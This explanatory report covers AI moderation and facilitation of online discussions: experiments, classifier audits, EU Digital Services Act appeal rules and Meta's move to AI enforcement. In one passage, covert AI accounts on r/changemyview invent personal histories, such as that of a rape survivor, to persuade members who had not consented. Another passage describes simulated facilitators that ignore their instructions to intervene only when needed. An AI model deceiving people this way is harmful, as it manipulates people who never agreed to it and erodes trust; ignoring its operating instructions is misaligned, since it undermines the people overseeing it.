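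*Inform, Explain, or Control* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023) studied private messages to quiet group members. The researchers divided 163 paid online workers among 40 group chats and gave each group 25 minutes to write a three-sentence advertisement for a charity bake sale. After 8 and 16 minutes, a program called FacilitatorBot identified the member who had sent the fewest messages and used the fewest different words, and privately asked that person to share more opinions. It told the others that they were contributing as much as everyone else.

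Along with these messages, members of some groups learned that the program was 77 per cent accurate. Members of other groups received an explanation of how it worked, their own message and word counts, and the average for the rest of their group. A third set could make the program more or less sensitive to their own silence. The remaining groups got none of these additions.

The explanation worked best of the three. Members who received it rated their understanding of the program at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 in the other groups. They also contributed more useful material than those who learned the accuracy figure. One participant in an accuracy group pointed out that a person who disagreed with the program could dismiss its verdict as an error. Doing so is bad for participation, but it is reasonable when the program is wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

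The sensitivity setting was a placebo, and members who had it felt no more in control than those in the other groups. They rated their group experience at 5.5 out of 7, about a point below everyone else, and some worried that the setting let quiet people avoid contributing. People asked for less sensitivity after 6 of the 16 messages saying they were too quiet, but after only 7 of the 74 saying they were contributing normally. Because the setting changed nothing, the experiment is weak evidence against giving people real control.

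None of the additions clearly helped with the task either. The groups without any additions wrote the best advertisements, averaging 3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for the groups that had the explanation. Do and colleagues suggest that the extra text distracted people. There were only ten groups of each kind, and of the three comparisons with the groups that had no additions, only the one with the sensitivity setting was clearly significant.

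The explanation did reveal a flaw that the accuracy figure did not. The program picked one member every eight minutes, so somebody would always come last, even in a group where everyone was contributing well. People could also learn from the explanation how to avoid being picked. One participant described feeling an urge to count words instead of thinking about the advertisement.

### Letting the speaker decide

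If the AI offers its advice while Tom is still typing, Tom can decide what to do with it. He doesn't have to wait for a moderator, and he knows better than any moderator whether a milder sentence still says what he means. D-ESC's rewording tool could be used this way. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues had already studied suggested rewordings that a speaker could accept or refuse.

Shin and colleagues tested a lighter form of advice in South Korea. In their first study, 421 adults read a contentious discussion, wrote a comment, and received either general feedback or an AI score for how positive or negative the comment sounded. They could then revise the comment, and 87 of them (20.67 per cent) did. People were more likely to revise after a score than after general feedback, whatever they thought of AI beforehand. Among those who revised, people with lower scores improved their tone more.

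*AI-Mediated Communication for Civil Online Discussion*, a project page that appears to describe the same research, puts the increase at about 62 per cent. If the two groups were the same size, roughly 16 per cent of people would have revised after general feedback and 26 per cent after seeing a score. The project also tested AI-written alternatives that people could adopt or ignore.

In a second study, 348 people who knew nothing about the feedback judged the revised comments more positive. They also saw less conflict in discussions whose comments had been revised after a score than in discussions with unrevised comments. General feedback produced no such difference.

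Nearly four in five people left their comments unchanged, but many of those comments may have needed no change, so the feedback didn't necessarily fail with all of them. A sentiment score can also be a poor guide to revision. Dana's first post, which said the plan would ruin her, was negative but civil. A low score might have led her to sound more cheerful about losing her business, so it matters that she was free to ignore the score.

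Participants can also control a message written on behalf of a whole group. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, collects people's opinions on a political question and drafts statements that the group might accept. The members rank and criticise the drafts, and the system then writes a new version. If a draft covered only closing the high street when children travel to school, Ruth could object that her parking space was left out, and the next version could include it. Ranking alone would protect her less, because people who don't need to park there could outvote her.

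This kind of control takes time and requires everyone to take part. Tessler and colleagues also worked with groups assembled for the study, which lacked the old grievances and customs of an established community.

### A moderator's approval or a participant's choice

The largest field test of voluntary conversations with an AI ran on Reddit from August 2023 to April 2024 and included 893 people. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people to a private chat with an AI after moderators had removed their toxic comments. The researchers approached the moderators of 58 communities, and seven communities eventually agreed to take part.

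People exercised control mostly before the conversations began. The moderators decided whether to allow the experiment in their communities. The researchers tested the chatbots by pretending to be difficult users and adjusted the chatbots' instructions. Each participant had to consent. The chatbots then conducted the conversations automatically. Depending on the group, they told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged people to reflect on their behaviour. A control group consented but had no conversation.

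The conversations often went better than one might expect. The researchers read 150 of them and found some self-reflection in 21 per cent and some hostility in another 21 per cent. These rates varied considerably with the chatbot's approach, with hostility as low as 11 per cent and reflection as high as 38 per cent. Yet none of the approaches significantly reduced toxic behaviour over the following month, compared with the control group. With 893 people in six groups, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and newer models might do better. Still, someone who approved these messages because they led to thoughtful replies would have been relying on a poor predictor of later behaviour.

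Voluntary participation also limited the experiment's reach, as only about 12 per cent of the people contacted responded. Participants with a more hostile record were less likely to have a positive conversation, and Foote and colleagues suggest the chats may have worked best with people who were already unlikely to be toxic. Optional rewording could have the same weakness if Tom accepts suggestions only when he is calm.

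A moderator can step in when Tom refuses a rewording. She can also consider Dana, who has to read what he writes but has no say in whether he accepts the change. However, the moderator may arrive fifty minutes late, and she can only guess whether an edited sentence still expresses Tom's view. Park, Park and Jeong note in *Helping or Hindering* that researchers have rarely compared blocking comments directly with methods that try to preserve the writer's meaning, so there is little evidence about which problem is worse in practice.

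A forum can use different controls for private suggestions and public messages. If the AI suggests a rewording that only Tom can see, he can refuse it without affecting anyone else, and sending it to a moderator first would mainly delay it. A message posted in the thread also affects Dana and Ruth, who haven't agreed to anything. A moderator's approval is more useful there, provided she has time to read the latest posts and the message expires if she doesn't review it soon enough.

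## Side effects and how to detect them

A moderator who approves the removal of Tom's insult can judge the post, but she can't see what removing it will lead to. Tom may learn the rule, stop posting, or take his anger to another forum. Other members may speak more freely or more cautiously. The moderator may change too, if she gets used to relying on the system to pick out the posts that need her attention.

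### The person whose post disappears

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) tested whether deleting rule-breaking comments changes users' behaviour on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some users keep commenting after they break a rule and before a moderator deletes the offending comment, so the researchers could see how they behaved before being corrected. Deletion reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways.

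People may react better to moderation by a bot than by a human. *Who, Why, and How* examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and found that users complied more and censored themselves less after a bot had moderated them. But the study did not assign cases to bots and humans at random. If bots mostly handle simple faults, such as a missing tag in a title, that could explain the difference, because users can correct these easily and have little to resent.

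Resentment is also easy to miss because it may affect only a few people. After Reddit banned many communities in 2020, the former members who stayed on the site became slightly less toxic on average, but a small minority became much more toxic. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, if 95 each posted one fewer insult a month and five each posted ten more, the total would fall by 45, hiding the five who had become much worse. Perera and colleagues warn that restricting people to protect a community can make them feel censored and contribute to radicalisation.

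### The community and its neighbours

Some communities try to prevent harassment by keeping out the people they expect it from. *Online Harassment and Content Moderation* (Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues) describes how Twitter users can subscribe to a *block list*, a list of accounts that can't interact with them. A subreddit can do something similar with a bot.

Nguyen, Rai and Maruping (2024), in *Understanding the Unintended Effects of Human-Machine Moderation in Addressing Harassment*, studied Reddit communities that added a bot of this kind to their human moderators. They predicted three side effects: members would become *emboldened* and harass outsiders more, membership would decline (*disengagement*), and harassment would *spill over* into other communities that discuss the same topic. The predictions draw on theories of how people divide themselves into groups and seek out views like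 their own.

The researchers scored 4 million comments for harassment with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. They then used *Bayesian structural time series*, a method that learns the pattern before an intervention and projects it forward. The estimated effect is the gap between the projection and what happened. To test for emboldening, they identified whom the harassment targeted by sorting comments with a topic model that starts from keywords specific to each community. They compared average harassment of outsiders before and after the bot arrived, and looked for a sudden jump at that date.

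The article's abstract reports evidence of disengagement and spillover but doesn't give the size of either effect. It states no result for emboldening, so that effect is best treated as a prediction. The two reported effects could have another cause, because moderators are likely to install a blocking bot when a conflict is getting worse. If the conflict then drives members away and spreads to similar communities, comparing these outcomes with the projection from earlier months may make them look like effects of the bot.

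Banning a whole community can also push conflict onto other platforms, from which it can return. Many of the people who moved from three banned subreddits to fringe platforms were still active on Reddit, and they became more toxic there.

Other kinds of automation appear to help communities. *Machine-assisted Regulation, Online Participation and Human Moderation* (He, Hong and Santanam, 2020) found that machine moderation increased participation across 161 subreddits. This need not contradict Nguyen and colleagues, since a bot that enforces posting rules is very different from one that excludes a group of people. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* examined 412 million Facebook comments and found that automatic deletion reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even among people whose own comments had not been deleted.

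Bots can also change who talks to whom. Safadi, Lalor and Berente (2024) analysed almost 70 million Reddit posts and distinguished between participants' bots and moderators' bots. Participants' bots were associated with less direct reciprocity, where people answer those who have answered them, and more generalised reciprocity, where people help others without expecting the same person to reply. Moderators' bots made attention less likely to flow to members who already had plenty. That might help Ruth get an answer, but it could also loosen the ties between regular members. Whether such a change is harmful depends on the community's purpose.

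None of these studies measured whether moderation suppresses justified anger. That would require someone to judge whether the anger was reasonable, which a toxicity score cannot show. If Ruth writes angrily that nobody cares where she parks, and then gives up after the system flags her, the forum's toxicity figures improve even if her anger was justified.

### What moderators hand over

Bots do not seem to reduce volunteer moderators' work. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, a study of 156 subreddits by He and colleagues, found that moderators did 20.9 per cent more policing after their communities began using bots, particularly of rules that call for subjective judgment. They also gave members more explanations and suggestions, and were more likely to stay on as moderators.

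But He and colleagues also found that the moderators' role as ordinary members weakened. This could eventually affect their decisions, because a moderator who no longer chats on the town's forum is less likely to know that Dana and Tom fell out last year.

These findings show an increase in policing, but not whether moderators' judgment improved or declined. The bots of that period probably left most subjective decisions to people. A language model that applies a written policy can make those decisions too, so the findings provide little evidence about Neumann and colleagues' concern that moderators will lose the knowledge they need to write good rules.

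### Errors that fall unevenly

A forum can have an acceptable error rate overall while most of its mistakes affect a few groups. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services that score text for hate or toxicity. They sent more than five million queries in 2024, using four collections of texts that people or models had labelled. The table gives the results for two of the collections, one made up mainly of long comments with explicit hate and the other focused on implied hate and stereotypes.

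| Service | Explicit: harmless texts flagged | Explicit: hateful texts missed | Implied: harmless texts flagged | Implied: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

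The differences between groups could be much larger. In a third collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It also did badly on texts about disability, which would affect Ruth if she mentioned her wheelchair. A useful classifier should usually score a hateful text higher than a harmless one. On test sets built around disability, Google's service did so only 41 to 45 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

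Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for a group, such as "black", to detect hate. A service that does this can flag harmless posts in which people mention their own group, and miss attacks on the same people that don't name it. The services also flagged too much *counter-speech*, in which people answer hate and often have to repeat some of it, as Ruth did when she quoted Tom.

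Part of the difference between groups could come from the test texts, if they include more borderline cases about one group than another. The researchers therefore also wrote pairs of neutral sentences that differ only in the word for the group. If the score changes when "white" is replaced with "black", the word must have caused the change. A small forum could run this test on its own system in an afternoon.

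The services may have improved since 2024, and customers can change the score at which a post counts as hateful. But newer language models have similar problems. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that these models performed poorly on implicit bias and on groups poorly represented in their training data. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether models could recognise reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility. It measured agreement with human judges by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across three slurs, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities, including one slur on which nearly every model scored below zero.

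One model in that audit, ShieldGemma, gave lower violation scores to hostile and reclaimed uses alike, so it appeared to improve without getting better at telling them apart. A platform that counted only wrongful removals would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in abuse getting through.

A tool that suggests rewordings to soften insults might also change the writer's dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six language models the beginning of a real tweet, "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five preferred to continue it with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room", although both are valid. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose for themselves when a model used the dialect. A moderator who checks only whether the new version is polite would probably approve such a change.

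### Whether to tell people about the AI

Perera and colleagues' doubts about openness leave a forum with a dilemma, because disclosure may weaken the facilitator's messages, but without it members have no chance to refuse them.

The same paper offers a strong argument for disclosure in its principle that people need to know a system's goals to judge whether its influence is worth accepting. A secret facilitator violates this principle even if everyone becomes kinder.

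There is little evidence about how much harm disclosure does. In the survey experiment described earlier, people rated a message as less warm and less competent when they thought an AI had written it. But in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) found that people on r/askreddit and r/science posted more after seeing moderators' public explanations for removing other people's posts. Visible moderation evidently doesn't always make people withdraw, though an explained removal is very different from an AI that tries to change how people argue.

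An experiment on r/changemyview shows that secrecy can do harm. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-controlled accounts argue with members without telling the members or the moderators. Some accounts claimed painful personal histories, including that of a rape survivor. The researchers revealed the experiment to the moderators in 2025 and defended it, saying that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments.

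The moderators objected that their members had come to talk to people and had not agreed to be test subjects. According to Community Signal, a podcast about managing online communities, the moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and told the community what had happened. The podcast's host, Patrick O'Keefe, called the experiment "emotional exploitation".

The researchers were right that people behave differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. If anything justifies studying covert persuasion covertly, this does, but it does not justify running a forum's facilitator that way. The forum needs to know how people respond to a facilitator that it discloses. The case for secrecy also depends on how much disclosure would reduce the AI's persuasiveness, which the experiment could not measure because it had no group that knew about the AI.

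A person checked each comment in this experiment, which is a form of human review. But the reviewers were the people who wanted the experiment to go ahead, and nobody who represented the community knew about it.

Secrecy also does harm that appears only when the secret comes out. Anyone who now reads a stranger's moving story on r/changemyview has reason to wonder whether a person wrote it. In *Scalable Evaluation of Online Facilitation Strategies via Synthetic Simulation of Discussions*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) argue that researchers should use AI facilitators in real communities only if they disclose them and get explicit consent, because hidden ones can erode trust and may break EU law.

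Forum operators can be open about using an AI facilitator without attaching a warning to every message. They could announce that it is present, who runs it and what it is for, and let members mute it. In a trial, they could withhold only the list of threads where it is active. Members might still feel watched, but they could say so, and the operators could ask them about it.

### What a falling count can hide

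In a hypothetical forum, members write 1,000 comments in a month, and 100 of them are toxic. After the forum introduces an AI facilitator, they write 800 comments in a month, and 80 are toxic. The toxic share is 10 per cent in both months, and the forum has lost 180 harmless comments along with 20 toxic ones. The operator could still truthfully announce that toxic comments had fallen by 20 per cent.

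Even this assumes that people would have kept writing 1,000 comments a month without the facilitator. Testing that assumption requires a comparison with a similar forum that had no facilitator. If that forum also began with 1,000 comments a month, 100 of them toxic, its counts for the second month could overturn the conclusion.

| Second month in the forum without a facilitator | Apparent effect of the facilitator |
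|---|---|
| 1,000 comments, 100 toxic | People wrote a fifth less, and the tone did not change |
| 800 comments, 80 toxic | None, because both forums became quieter |
| 800 comments, 120 toxic | It prevented 40 toxic comments without reducing discussion |

A falling rate can also mislead if the classifier that measures it makes more errors on some groups' comments than on others'. Suppose 200 of the original 1,000 comments are harmless but written in a dialect, and the classifier wrongly flags 40 of them. It flags 60 of the other 800, so the measured rate is 10 per cent. If everyone who writes in the dialect leaves, the rate falls to 60 in 800, or 7.5 per cent, although nobody has become more polite. The risk is greater when the same classifier both triggers the intervention and measures its success.

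Perera and colleagues propose judging a community's health by several outcomes, including how many people unsubscribe, how many posts break the rules, what share of those posts moderators remove, and how strongly members downvote toxic posts. They note that a lot of moderator activity can be a good or a bad sign. A forum should also record who leaves and ask some of them why, since Ruth's departure would look the same in the figures as if she had moved to another town.

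### Trying an intervention on a simulated community

A simulation lets designers look for harm before they expose anyone to it. The one planned for D-ESC models a community's number of users and the quality of its posts, and links both to the work of moderators. The researchers wanted to capture a pattern they call "Logistic, Overshoot, and Collapse", in which a community grows quickly until it has more posts than its moderators can handle. Quality falls, but newcomers keep arriving for a while, so the community grows beyond the size it can sustain and then shrinks.

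The researchers wanted to use a subreddit's history to learn the strength of each link, which would give them a "digital twin" on which to test interventions. They had begun to fit the model to different subreddits but had not finished a version moderators could use.

Such a model could show in advance that a stricter filter would drive away more users than it protected. But it can only reveal side effects that its designers thought to include. A model that contains only users, post quality and moderation, for example, cannot show a quarrel moving to another forum. The links between its variables are also based on past behaviour, which may be a poor guide to how people will react to a new kind of intervention.

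Language models can simulate the individual members instead. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos built SynDisco, a program in which models play both the users and the facilitator. They created 30 characters with different social backgrounds and made some neutral, some trolls and some devoted to the community. After each user's comment, the facilitator could speak or stay silent. Ten more simulated people rated every comment for toxicity from 1 to 5.

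A facilitator with only basic instructions lowered toxicity in these discussions by 0.43, from an estimated starting level of 2.16 without a facilitator. Instructions based on guidelines for human facilitators at Cornell University's Regulation Room lowered it by only 0.28 at first, but the reduction grew by about 0.02 with each comment. Based on the published estimates, the Regulation Room instructions would lower toxicity more than the basic ones after about eight comments, so a short test and a long one could favour different facilitators. The facilitation strategy and the passage of time together account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in toxicity.

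The experiment also did not reveal an obvious side effect. The facilitators intervened at almost every opportunity, despite instructions to speak only when necessary, and the simulated users tolerated it. The researchers cite evidence that real people become irritated and more toxic after repeated, needless interventions, so a designer who trusted the toxicity scores would have approved a facilitator that real users might find unbearable.

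Better instructions might make simulated users less patient, but any resentment of interruptions would then mostly reflect those instructions. When the researchers added trolls, the other characters became more toxic, as their instructions encouraged them to. The effect shrank when the researchers removed those instructions. The researchers recommend SynDisco for early testing, where it can show that a facilitator talks too much or ignores its instructions, but it cannot show how many real people would leave.

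### Trials in real communities

The most convincing way to find a side effect is to introduce the intervention in randomly chosen places and compare them with the rest. The two groups should differ only by chance and by the intervention. The town's forum could activate its facilitator in a random half of its threads, but a member annoyed in one thread may still be annoyed when posting in another. Randomizing whole forums instead of threads avoids this problem but requires many forums.

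A study can overestimate a facilitator's effect if conflict spills over into the comparison forum. Suppose toxic comments fall from 100 to 80 in the forum with the facilitator and rise from 100 to 110 in the comparison forum because some of the quarrel has moved there. Subtracting one change from the other gives an apparent reduction of 30, but the two forums together have only ten fewer toxic comments than before. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing comparison forums that share few members or topics with the facilitated ones, and by separately measuring toxic comments in forums that share many.

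Trials also miss harms that are rare or slow. If 10 per cent of members normally leave during a trial and the facilitator raises this to 12 per cent, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 200 people in each group, they could reliably detect only a rise to about 20 per cent or more. A small trial that finds no significant increase in departures is therefore weak evidence that the facilitator is harmless. A month-long trial would also be unlikely to show whether moderators gradually lose their judgment.

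Where a randomised trial is impossible, researchers can sometimes use an existing threshold. The Facebook study compared threads in which a comment scored just above or just below the threshold for automatic deletion. Such comments are nearly identical, so later differences between their threads probably result from the deletion. The method doesn't require withholding moderation from anyone for research, but its results apply only to borderline comments. They don't show what happens when a system mistakenly gives a post like Ruth's a very high score and deletes it.

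Large platforms in the EU are legally required to assess some of these risks, but the moderators of a small forum have to set their own limits. They should do so before the trial starts, when nobody yet has a favourable result to defend. They might agree to compare departures every two weeks and stop the trial if threads or forums with the AI facilitator are losing five percentage points more of their members than those without it. They could stop at once if the facilitator revealed something private or mocked a person in distress. Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely, but a needless pause does little harm. Someone other than the facilitator's developer should be able to switch it off, and members should know how to reach that person.

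## Reasons, human review and appeal on large platforms

As adopted in 2022, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user, involve qualified staff in deciding complaints, and assess the harm their own systems may cause. It does not require a person to approve a removal or suspension beforehand, so human review is guaranteed only afterwards, and only if somebody complains.

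Suppose the town is in Ireland, and Ruth also has an account on a large platform, where she has written about wheelchair access for ten years. A stranger sends her a message threatening to push her chair into traffic. She posts a screenshot with the caption "This is what I get for asking where to park." A classifier detects a threat in the image, and the platform permanently disables her account.

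### The notice

Article 17 requires the platform to send Ruth a *statement of reasons* by the time the suspension takes effect. The platform must tell her what it has restricted and for how long, which facts it relied on, which law or rule it applied, and why it thinks she broke it. It must also disclose any use of automated tools, including whether they detected the post, and explain how she can contest the decision.

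The reasons must be specific enough for Ruth to contest the decision effectively. If she were told only "Your account broke our rules on violence", she would have to guess which of ten years of posts had caused the problem. If the platform identified the screenshot and described it as a threat to injure someone, she could answer that she was the person threatened.

However, she could not check whether the stated reason was the real one. The platform has to disclose that it used automation, but not which words or pixels triggered the flag, and it may not know. According to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a Meta employee told the Guardian in November 2026 that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the company's systems rank and classify posts. The employee said this made it very hard to identify the reasons for some moderation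 decisions. A company in that position can still name a rule, but it will struggle to explain the decision accurately.

The platform must also send its statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records whether the content was detected automatically and whether the decision was automated. Researchers can count automated decisions, but they rely on the platforms' descriptions. They cannot see the posts, so Ruth's suspension would look to them like any other account closed for threatening violence.

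Article 23 adds some protection against suspension, but only for users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform must first warn them and consider the number of such posts, their share of all the user's posts, their seriousness and the user's intent. These details are more informative than D-ESC's sentence about 74 removed posts, which omitted the total. Article 23 would not help Ruth, whose platform closed her account over a single supposed breach of its own rules.

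### The complaint

Under Article 20, Ruth has at least six months to complain, free of charge, through the platform's electronic system. The platform must give her a reasoned answer and restore her account promptly if she shows that the decision was wrong. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

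The phrase does not specify how much the person has to do. A reviewer who takes six seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation to reject Ruth's complaint has taken part in the decision, but automation bias could make the reviewer's part worthless. The Act does not set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to form a view before seeing the recommendation.

A reviewer also needs to hear from the user. In Ruth's case, one sentence from her would probably settle the matter. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that the appeal systems of Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their case or provide evidence. Meta, which owns both, disagreed that it had broken the law. A preliminary finding does not establish a breach, and the company can reply to it.

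People who report a post can use the same procedure when the platform decides to leave it up, and they can face the same problem of automated handling. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally* describes how users ridiculed a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education by altering footage of her television interview with AI. Meta automatically closed a report about one of the videos and then the appeal. It removed the video for bullying only after the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, took up the case.

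### Outside review

If the platform rejects Ruth's complaint, Article 21 entitles her to take it to any independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body may charge her no more than a nominal fee and should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in a complex case. If she wins, the platform has to pay the body's fees and reimburse her reasonable costs.

Both sides must deal with the body in good faith, but its decision does not bind them, so it cannot force the platform to restore Ruth's account. She could still go to court for a binding judgment, but that would probably take more time and money than most people would spend on a social media account.

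The Oversight Board can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts, but it has no authority to hear users' appeals about disabled accounts. McConnell, a member of the Board, describes a "constant drumbeat" of requests from such users in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, and hopes the Board will be able to take more account cases in future.

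### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The share of appealed decisions that a platform reverses depends on how often the platform was wrong, who appeals, and how many mistakes the reviewers notice. A reversal rate of 30 per cent therefore does not mean that 30 per cent of all the platform's decisions were wrong.

Let e be the share of removals that are wrong. Let a be the share of wrongly affected users who appeal, b the share of rightly affected users who appeal, and c the share of mistaken removals that reviewers correct on appeal. If reviewers never reverse a correct removal, then

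reversal rate = eac / (ea + (1 − e)b)

The table applies this to 1,000 hypothetical removals, of which 100 are wrong. In each case, 30 of the 100 wrongly affected users appeal.

| Rightly affected users who appeal | Mistakes corrected on appeal | Appeals | Reversal rate | Wrong removals still in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 75 | 32% | 76 |
| 5% | 20% | 75 | 8% | 94 |
| 1% | 80% | 39 | 62% | 76 |

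The error rate is 10 per cent in every row. The platform in the second row looks the most accurate only because its reviewers repeat most of the original mistakes, which gives it the lowest reversal rate. Even the better reviewers leave 76 wrong removals in place, 70 of them because the users never appealed.

A 2026 case on TikTok shows that an appeal can fail to correct a mistake. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, posted a video with advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it under a rule against violence and crime. According to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), automated systems had identified the supposed violation, and TikTok rejected the charity's appeal without a meaningful explanation. TikTok lifted the penalty on the account only after someone completed a quiz about its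 guidelines.

Full Fact published its account on 2 April. By 7 April TikTok had confirmed reinstating the video after a "moderation error". The mistake and the failed appeal are well documented. Full Fact's explanation that the system reacted to keywords or themes is a reasonable guess, but TikTok did not confirm it. It is also unclear whether a person ever considered the appeal.

The rejection would count in appeal statistics as evidence that the original decision was right. TikTok's claim to remove 99.3 per cent of violating content would not reveal the mistake either, because it covers the harmful posts TikTok catches, not the harmless ones it removes. The charity had a website and an audience, but most users whose appeals fail have no comparable way to draw attention to an error.

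A very high reversal rate can be just as hard to interpret. In 2022 the Oversight Board considered a political cartoon showing Colombian police beating a man. Meta had added it to a bank of forbidden images, so its systems automatically removed every copy they found. According to an unofficial copy of a Verge story about the decision, 215 people appealed and 98 per cent of the appeals succeeded. That rate concerned one image, so it doesn't measure Meta's accuracy in general, but it was a clear sign that the cartoon didn't belong in the bank. Meta's reviewers reversed individual removals, but the cartoon stayed in the bank and the system kept removing copies until the Board intervened.

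### What Meta publishes about its errors

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year and break these indicators down by the EU's official languages. Arabic and Turkish are not among these languages, so users who write in them have no guarantee of a separate figure, even if they live in the EU.

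Meta also publishes a worldwide measure called *precision*, the share of the content it acted against that broke its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first figures, more than 90 per cent for Facebook and more than 87 per cent for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026. By Meta's own count, about one in every eleven or twelve of its actions against content was therefore a mistake.

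Meta calculated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in the third quarter of 2025. The number of mistakes could still be large. If people produced 300 billion items and Meta removed 0.5 per cent of them, or 1.5 billion, a 10 per cent error rate would mean 150 million wrongful removals in three months.

Precision has an important advantage over a reversal rate, because Meta estimates it from samples of the content it acted against, whether or not anyone appealed. The measure covers most of the company's enforcement actions. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label the sampled items according to the company's policies. Sometimes two people check an item, and a third decides if they disagree. Sampling can correct the bias caused by users who never appeal, but not a misunderstanding that the reviewers share. For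 example, if they all mistake a screenshot of a threat for a threat, they will count Ruth's suspension as correct.

The published figures also combine human and machine decisions, so an increase in precision does not show that either improved. They don't separate deleted posts from disabled accounts. A brief failure can also go unnoticed in the average. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very short part of the last quarter of 2025, but does not give the number of people affected.

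### Meta's plan to use more AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would introduce each system only once it consistently outperformed existing methods. In early tests, Meta reported, its AI found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60 per cent. Meta had previously covered about 80 languages and expected the new systems to cover those spoken by 98 per cent of people online.

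In its announcement, Meta said people would keep a "key role" in the most consequential decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) goes further and gives people the final decision on those appeals. The second promise would help Ruth much more, because a person could play a key role by choosing the system's threshold or checking a sample of its decisions without ever seeing her complaint.

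According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times, language models replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review in 2025. The company planned to raise that share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of 2026. One insider said that the models still removed harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change.

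Meta had trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers. This is a sensible way to teach a system the company's policies, but the system can also learn the reviewers' habits, as D-ESC could. If Meta then measures the models against similar reviewers, neither the training nor the test will expose a mistake that most reviewers make.

Better detection may already have had some effect. Meta estimated that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had said in March that it was also using AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Part of the fall could therefore come from the change in measurement, particularly if the models that detect violations and those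 that measure prevalence miss the same posts.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) cautiously welcomed the plan. They thought it could reduce false positives, give users better explanations and spare reviewers from disturbing material, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including those from tests in which people deliberately try to make the systems fail, and to regularly audit real decisions.

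### What the Oversight Board found about account bans

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision about a permanently disabled account, in a case that Meta had chosen and referred as a pilot. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board found that the posts were credible threats and that Meta was right to ban him.

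Meta's most serious failure was acting too late. It did not review either threat promptly, and the journalist got help only by contacting employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed a post that called her a "whore" but left the threats online. It found the threats and disabled the account only after she complained again. The Board concluded that a target without such contacts would have had no recourse.

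The delay also mattered for the person who lost his account, since earlier sanctions might have given him a chance to change. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but only from live broadcasting. Instagram had no temporary suspension between these restrictions and a permanent ban. The Board doubted that a ban on broadcasting would deter someone who broke the rules in ordinary posts, and many users never broadcast.

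Meta's published rules were also confusing. Meta disables some accounts after a single violation, if it is serious enough, and others after a series of *strikes*, recorded penalties that expire after a year. The threshold at which a user may be blocked from posting for 30 days was five strikes on one Meta page and ten on another. Ruth could read both pages and still not know whether she was close to losing her account.

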